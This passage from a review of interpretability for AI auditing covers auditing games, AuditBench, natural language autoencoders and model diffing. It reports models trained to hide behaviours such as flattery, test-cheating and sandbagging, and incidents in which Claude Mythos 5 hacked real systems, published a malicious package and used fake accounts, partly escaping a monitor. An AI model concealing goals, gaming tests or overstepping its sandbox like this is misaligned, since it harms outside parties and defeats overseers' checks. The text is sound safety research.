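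This is weak evidence for looking inside models, since the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The team could also have succeeded in principle, because when researchers had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. Adding random noise to the activations, a white-box method, did much worse. Marks reports that the model then revealed its goal in about 0.7% of answers to probing questions, compared with 0.1–0.2% without the noise.

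### A search through suspicious documents

The training data contained documents that described the secret at length. Marks's team had also trained its sparse autoencoder on those documents, so the autoencoder could learn features for them. An auditor who saw such a feature activate in a conversation, and looked up the passages where it was strongest, would find the documents. Critics can therefore say that the autoencoder served as an elaborate search engine. A goal that arose by accident during training might not be described in any document.

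Marks accepts much of this. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and needs no access to a model's internals, was a good alternative in the game. Marks thinks such a result can mean that the autoencoder's task was less impressive than it looked, or that interpretability beats other methods less often than people thought. Marks mainly draws the second conclusion from the game, because training data was easier to understand by ordinary means than the team had realised.

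The replication partly answers the objection. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and examined it with an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents about the biases. One of the 20 most active features responded both to those documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in parentheses or recommending a film. The black-box tricks that had worked on the original model almost never worked on this one.

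But the researchers already knew the secret, and they chose the feature using prompts from the model's training data. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual meaning. The researchers didn't run a game with the new model, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team win one.

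### Auditors that can start afresh

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic replaced them with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

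Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning, so features seem to have helped even an agent that could search the documents. In one example, the agent used features to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested the agent on the same game they had used to develop it.

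A second Anthropic agent relied on conversation alone. It held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, although a person had to review many transcripts to identify them. It also found unplanned behaviour in the Claude 4 models, which Anthropic described when it released the models.

Researchers have since also tried natural language autoencoders on the game. But we can't tell from one model with one secret which tools work in general.

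### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that gave nothing away or by using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalised answers that confessed. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

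Concealment training with KTO made the models confess much less often. The confession rate fell from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for models trained on conversations.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

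Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator prompts the model. With prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's answer. With user sampling, it has the model write the user's next message, and with text completion, it has the model continue a text outside any conversation. The researchers also made a "scaffolded" version of each tool, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the investigator reads all the results. Petri, another black-box tool, gives the investigator summaries of conversations that an automated auditor has already held with the model.

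| Investigator's tools | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

These figures come from the revised paper. The AuditBench announcement in March 2026 put the chat-only rate slightly higher, at about 37%.

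The best white-box tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A steering vector derived from prefill attacks ranked second. Sparse autoencoders added little, as did the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next token.

How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The easiest models to audit were those trained on documents and then taught by imitation to conceal their behaviour. On these, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Without honesty steering, the other four averaged about 51%. But scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. On models trained with KTO, the white-box tools averaged nearly 4 points below chat alone.

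Black-box tools also failed on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had learned to conceal it through KTO. Nine of the 12 tools made the investigator less successful on these models, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that clever prompting works better than current interpretability tools on easier models, but neither approach helps much in finding the best-hidden behaviour.

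### What chat missed

One planted behaviour was a bias against regulating AI that appeared only when the model discussed specific legislation. In the easiest version of this model, activation oracles raised the success rate from 0% to 88%, according to the announcement. The revised paper gives almost the same result, with 14 successes in 16 runs compared with 1 for chat alone. The sparse autoencoder led to 8 successes. It showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear.

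The autoencoder did not improve on scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, which take fewer resources and each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. It would be an impressive spinoff if chat were the only alternative.

No white-box tool helped find another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When prompted through scaffolded user sampling to write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the model's answers to people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

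The comparison was not entirely even. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle always analysed the same 50 general prompts, and the investigator couldn't have them analyse its own. A behaviour that appears only with Anthropic researchers may leave no trace on such prompts. Scaffolded tools, by contrast, could follow the investigator's hints and try new inputs. However, the concealment training taught the models to resist questions and prefill attacks but not interpretability tools, which should have favoured the white-box tools.

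### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by asking a judge whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

The investigator underused its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could use plain text completion, it never did. On document-trained models, the scaffolded version reliably revealed behaviours that the investigator found in only about 15% of runs with the plain version.

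The investigator also pursued false leads, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. Petri's summaries distracted it too. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of the runs with summaries it used its questions to check ideas from them. The summaries helped it catch a model that deferred to mistaken users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but its success with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37.

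The investigator also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature was closely related to the secret, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the answer can easily see that such a feature is relevant, while an auditor sees it among many others and has to guess what it means.

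Defenders of interpretability can argue that AuditBench understates how useful their tools are, because text completion went from no benefit to the best result once a second model used it well, and white-box tools might gain as much from similar engineering. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

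Critics see the gap as a reason to distrust demonstrations in which researchers who know a secret point to a feature that matches it, as in the replicated auditing game. Better investigators might not help white-box tools catch up, because they would also get more out of black-box tools. The output of the autoencoder and activation oracle had already needed several rounds of filtering before an agent could use it.

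Marks doubts that complete, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. This view makes these results especially relevant to the spinoff argument. AuditBench modestly supports it on the easiest models, where some approximate tools improved on chat, but offers little reason to prefer those tools to better prompting. Marks also expects only about 35% of interpretability's value to come from discovering unexpected problems, so auditing games test only part of the value Marks expects.

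### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit. Training on a single behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a flaw that emerged from ordinary training might be more spread out.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still did much better on some models than on others, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. Training on the same data in a different order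 had little effect, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

The most realistic way to give a model a quirk was to mix the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training. Models made this way were usually among the hardest to interpret. Activation oracles also did worse when a model had learned its quirk by imitating another model's answers, identifying the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

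These findings suggest that white-box tools would do worse on natural flaws than on most planted ones. They don't show whether questioning would do better, because the researchers deliberately used quirks that an investigator could rarely guess from the models' ordinary answers.

Careless training can also make tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Their original training had damaged their general abilities, and some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. The researchers retrained the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in those that recovered the most ability. Among 19 of Szablewski's models, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general-knowledge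 test.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern mainly for the logit lens, in models far smaller than commercial ones. The finding still means nobody can correct AuditBench's results just by assuming that every tool would do worse on a natural flaw. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 paper on explaining models' behaviour, says it is unclear whether the gains from auditing tools carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

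Ordinary questioning can also fail. In another auditing game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) hid models that deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and black-box access was not enough to identify them. The most practical remedy they found was to train models further on the tested tasks to bring out hidden abilities. This sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had deliberately done badly before.

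AuditBench can't measure false alarms of this kind, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a test of Anthropic's audit process. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment, which made them easier to catch than the models in AuditBench.

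## Turning activations into text

The investigator in AuditBench often struggled to work out why a sparse autoencoder's features mattered. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA; Fraser-Taliente et al.), which describes activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic has since used it to investigate real attacks by its models.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

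loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. In a hypothetical case where always outputting h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

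The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the text turned to gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. They give snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

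Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to 0.6–0.8. The verbalizer is rewarded for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. To check whether the two models were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the summaries used at the start are one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

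Activation oracles, the best white-box tool in AuditBench, also put activations into words, but they learn from questions with known answers. For example, researchers tell a model to discuss quantum mechanics, take an activation from that conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about the conversation. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes tests of whether this skill extends to very different tasks, such as uncovering misalignment that fine-tuning introduced. Oracles can train only on properties that researchers can establish independently, whereas an NLA can train on any activation because its output is checked against the activation itself.

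An oracle is more convenient than an NLA for an auditor with a specific question, since an NLA may never mention the property the auditor is asking about. But the question may lead the oracle to make a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by about 10%. They give more weight to something an NLA mentions unprompted.

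### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

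The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

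This is a good result because the NLA suggested a cause that the researchers could confirm without it. A simple program that compared the language of each prompt with that of its answer could also have found the examples, but someone would have had to think of writing it, and a translation error in the training data is not an obvious explanation for a strange reply in Russian.

### The auditing game without the incriminating documents

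Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to Anthropic's auditing game, in which a model secretly exploits the biases of reward models. Earlier success had depended on access to the training documents describing those biases. This time the researchers trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text and gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the root cause in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations behind the answer. Some of these descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate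 in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits, and it did not reliably help in any version of the test.

The NLA had not trained on the incriminating documents, but it began as a copy of a model that had. Its training may have taught it to express what that model had already learned. Auditors could also start an NLA from a copy of a commercial model, so the test was fair. However, it doesn't show whether an NLA would help with a flaw that no training document describes.

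Ordinary search also worked well when the agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the secret almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched there. The NLA helped those agents. Its advantage is therefore clearest when auditors have no incriminating documents or look for them in the wrong place.

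### Suspicions that a model does not write down

Researchers can also use an NLA to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had another model check the NLA's descriptions of the activations at those tokens. They counted a response as aware if even one description indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested.

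By this measure, the rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never expressed suspicion in writing. The researchers chose the 5% threshold because the method had flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during programming and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on its website.

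Nobody can check these figures against what the model "believed". The researchers could only change how much a situation resembled a test and see whether the measure moved as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it rose or fell when they used steering vectors to strengthen or weaken the model's representation of being tested. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

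These checks support comparisons between conditions, but the percentages themselves depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose that each description has a 0.5% chance of indicating awareness, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n descriptions does so is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which is about 5% for 10 tokens, 22% for 50 and 63% for 200. The model would be the same in all three cases. A rate of 26% therefore does not mean that the model thought it was in a test 26% of the time.

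The method can also find less awareness of being tested than the model openly expresses, as it did on a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The 50 tokens were a small part of a very long response, and even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the open statements did not mention a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a probe, or simply asking the model whether the conversation was a test, might work too. But asking may lead the model to notice clues it had not put together before, and a deceptive model may lie. An NLA is less prone to both problems, but it takes far more computing than a question or a probe.

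### Descriptions that are partly invented

NLAs often confabulate, describing things that are not there. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The researchers found that broad claims about a text's subject were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true.

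False details may survive partly because the loss scores the rebuilt activation, so a wrong detail can help if it points the reconstructor towards the right subject. When the researchers deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing false but relevant claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones. Removing true claims hurt it most, but the differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were false. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

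A false claim about what the model was planning or suspected is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check by rereading the text. The researchers' measurements of confabulation did not cover such claims. This is a serious gap because these are the claims auditors mainly want from an NLA. Anthropic looks for repeated themes and confirms them by other methods.

The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so applying it to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, and they can't use the current version to monitor everything a model does.

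### What counted in the incident investigations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) was a harder test of these tools because it examined real behaviour that nobody had planted. Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

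In July, Anthropic accepted the explanation in the models' written reasoning that they thought their targets were simulated. By September, it considered Mythos 5's reasoning biased and its behaviour reckless. The strongest support for this change came from a test that did not require looking inside the model. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

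The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 decided to upload the package. The model wrote that the system might be real in about 11% of replays, which rose to 88% when the researchers added signs that it was real. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

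Anthropic then used NLAs to look for doubts the model had not written down. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated during 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. By this measure, signs of words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common when the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in similar text (8.2%).

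Neither result shows that the model was lying. In one, Mythos 5 wrote about a simulated payment page, but the description of its activation referred to a real Stripe checkout page. The activation might have represented a hidden belief that the page was real, or only that it looked exactly like Stripe's. In the other, descriptions of the model's answers to later questions mentioned "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests an innocent explanation. The model was arguing that its environment was simulated, so the phrase may only describe what it was writing.

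Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 "inconclusive on [its] own" and only weakly suggestive. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since written reasoning had misled the company in July. It also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Hiding the reasoning fixed the problem in this case, but it would have made matters worse in another incident, where the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

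In a separate incident in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI investigators Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues relied on simulated replications, the model's reasoning and its answers to questions. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

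They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. On this view, investigators can act on what a model did without first settling what it believed, which makes an NLA less necessary.

Internal evidence might be more useful for explaining why newer models behaved much better in similar tests, which the two investigations left open. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised the tests. Measuring how often each model recognised a test without saying so could help decide between these explanations. But if each model had its own NLA, a difference in these rates could come from the NLAs instead of the models.

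Interpretability also plays a small part in Anthropic's formal risk assessments. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability" as one of at least six topics under the claim that its models could not undermine its safety tests. Its August 2026 report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That report also describes the automated monitor that would have missed Mythos 5's attack. The monitor uses a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts, so it depends on what a model writes and does.

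### Who can claim the tool

An NLA looks more like a success for pragmatic interpretability than for ambitious reverse engineering, because it does not break activations into parts or explain how a model computes anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbalizer itself as a black box.

The method's origins also make it hard to credit to the long-horizon research programme. Members of Anthropic's interpretability team helped to develop it, but Kit Fraser-Taliente invented it during a fellowship supported by the company's alignment team. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, the same year Greenblatt argued that reverse engineering was far from useful. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic. Since several people had similar ideas, something like this method would probably have appeared soon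 anyway.

Long-horizon research has a stronger claim to credit for testing the NLA and deciding where to use it. For example, an attribution graph supported the NLA's explanation of why Opus 4.6 had misreported a tool's result. Sparse autoencoder features also generally agreed with the NLA's descriptions, although the descriptions were often too specific to compare exactly.

Earlier work mattered even more in the auditing game. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have this guidance and might choose the wrong layer.

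The older tools may also find things that an NLA cannot. A model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other white-box methods can detect it. Sparse autoencoders and probes also have less room to invent information, because their calculations are much simpler. These are good reasons to keep the older tools, but partial versions of them were enough for every check described here. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that an NLA for the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B could also help interpret sparse autoencoder features, producing reasonable labels for some of those they gave it. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and do not know why it sometimes works.

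## Comparing two versions of a model

The investigator in AuditBench could question only the finished model. Developers usually also have the version from before the latest training, so they can compare the two to look for what changed, which researchers call model diffing.

Explaining what changed between two versions of a model may be easier than explaining a whole model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the earlier training that gives a model its general knowledge, so it should alter fewer things. Fine-tuning is also when many worrying habits appear, such as flattering users.

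Model diffing is the clearest candidate for a spinoff of unfinished reverse engineering, because researchers can ignore everything the two versions share. A dictionary that misses much of the model may still contain the few features that changed. Nanda counts interpreting what a model learned in fine-tuning as one of the field's partial successes. However, comparing two versions cannot reveal a flaw that both have.

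### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one shared dictionary. Let x be the base model's activation and y the chat model's activation at the same layer on the same text. The encoder reads both and computes a single set of feature strengths f, from which two decoders rebuild the activations:

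x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ŷ = c + f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₙeₙ

Feature i therefore has one strength but two directions, dᵢ in the base model and eᵢ in the chat model. The original version minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖eᵢ‖)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of dᵢ. If the base model has no use for a feature, the penalty should shrink dᵢ to almost nothing. Researchers classify features by comparing the two lengths:

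Δᵢ = ½ (1 + (‖eᵢ‖ − ‖dᵢ‖) / max(‖eᵢ‖, ‖dᵢ‖))

Features that score between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, those below 0.1 as exclusive to the base model, and those above 0.9 as exclusive to the chat model. Equal lengths give a score of 0.5, while lengths of 0.1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model give 0.975.

Minder and colleagues found two ways the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a to the base activation and the crosscoder reproduces s of it. The loss includes (a − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the loss is smallest when the crosscoder leaves the concept out of the base model's description.

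The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models share into two features, one exclusive to each model. A shared feature with strength 1 and directions of length 1 adds λ(1 + 1) = 2λ to the penalty. Two exclusive features add λ(0 + 1) + λ(1 + 0), which is also 2λ, so the penalty is no lower for the single shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. The researchers found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in the same direction.

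To measure how often a crosscoder wrongly labels features "chat-only", researchers calculated how much of each such feature would best explain the base model's activations, and compared this with the amount for the chat model. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, most of the 3,176 features labeled chat-only were not specific to the chat model.

BatchTopK fixed this by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It keeps only the strongest, in this case an average of 100 at a time. Long directions are no longer penalized, and duplicates take up places that other features could use. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder were genuine. They included features for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own feelings.

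The researchers then added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They split the 3,176 features with the highest Δ into an upper and a lower half by Δ. Near the start of an answer, the upper half closed 50% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's, and the lower half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by Δ did not identify the ones that did most to close this gap.

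Even the repaired dictionary is incomplete. All its features together closed 59% of the gap over whole answers, and the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Copying the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate users' messages from answers is much simpler, and it closed at least as much of the gap as the best half of the features. That experiment shows where much of the difference between the models lies, but only the features suggest what it consists of. An auditor would also want to know whether a feature represents a new concept or an old one that the model now uses in new situations, which a crosscoder does not show.

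*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs. It recommends crosscoders as a first step for finding unexpected differences, which researchers should then confirm by other means.

### The misaligned persona

The best-known result from model diffing concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

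To find out why, the researchers used an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations before any of this fine-tuning. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each feature's average strength had changed.
2. They selected 1,000 features, mainly those that had increased most.
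3. They steered the models with each feature and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.
4. They read the passages on which those ten were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that use role-play. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Strengthening one of these characters makes the bad advice rewarded in fine-tuning more likely, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely.

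The feature also gave some early warning of misalignment. It was already much more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activity therefore predicted the effect of more bad data, but it does not prove that anything was wrong with the models trained on 5% bad data. A better example is a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The feature was more active in this model too, and although the model scored 0% on the main test, other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

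Training on correct examples was the easiest repair, and it did not need the feature. About 120 examples of correct code reduced the misalignment from insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers also wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona, so anyone who read their reasoning could have formed the persona hypothesis. Wang and colleagues say, however, that sparse autoencoders led them to it faster than simpler work with activations.

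They also describe this as a relatively easy case, since they already knew about the misbehaviour and could provoke it at will. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without prompts chosen to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to recognise them among the other features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which uses a similar comparison to trace misalignment to training data, still relies on researchers to choose features whose descriptions mention things like jailbreaks or deception.

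### Subtracting activations

Researchers can compare activations without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the differences across the texts. They then converted each average into words and used it as a steering vector.

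This was enough to reveal what many models had learned. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it with the average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it investigate 33 models with planted facts, habits or flaws. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances. The agent with the differences also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

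A stronger black-box baseline is to compare the two models' answers systematically. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model making this comparison did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and tended to describe differences more abstractly. The forum post *building and evaluating model diffing agents* finds that agents which question both versions do better than ordinary auditing agents when the change is subtle. However, when tested on a model with a secret behaviour, the agents found real differences but did not find that behaviour.

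### Where a reasoning model departs from its base

Researchers can also compare two models' predictions one token at a time. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. One version was trained with SimpleRL and the other with DAPO, a less restrictive method. The SimpleRL version's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions, and the DAPO version's were at more than 83%.

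The team then let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever their predictions differed enough. A few borrowed tokens were enough to match the trained model:

| Training method and test | Base model's accuracy | Tokens borrowed | Accuracy with borrowed tokens | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
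| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 3.9% | over 25% | 25.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | 1.5% | over 14% | 12.7% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 7.8% | over 44% | 44.8% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5% | 6.5% | over 33% | 32% |

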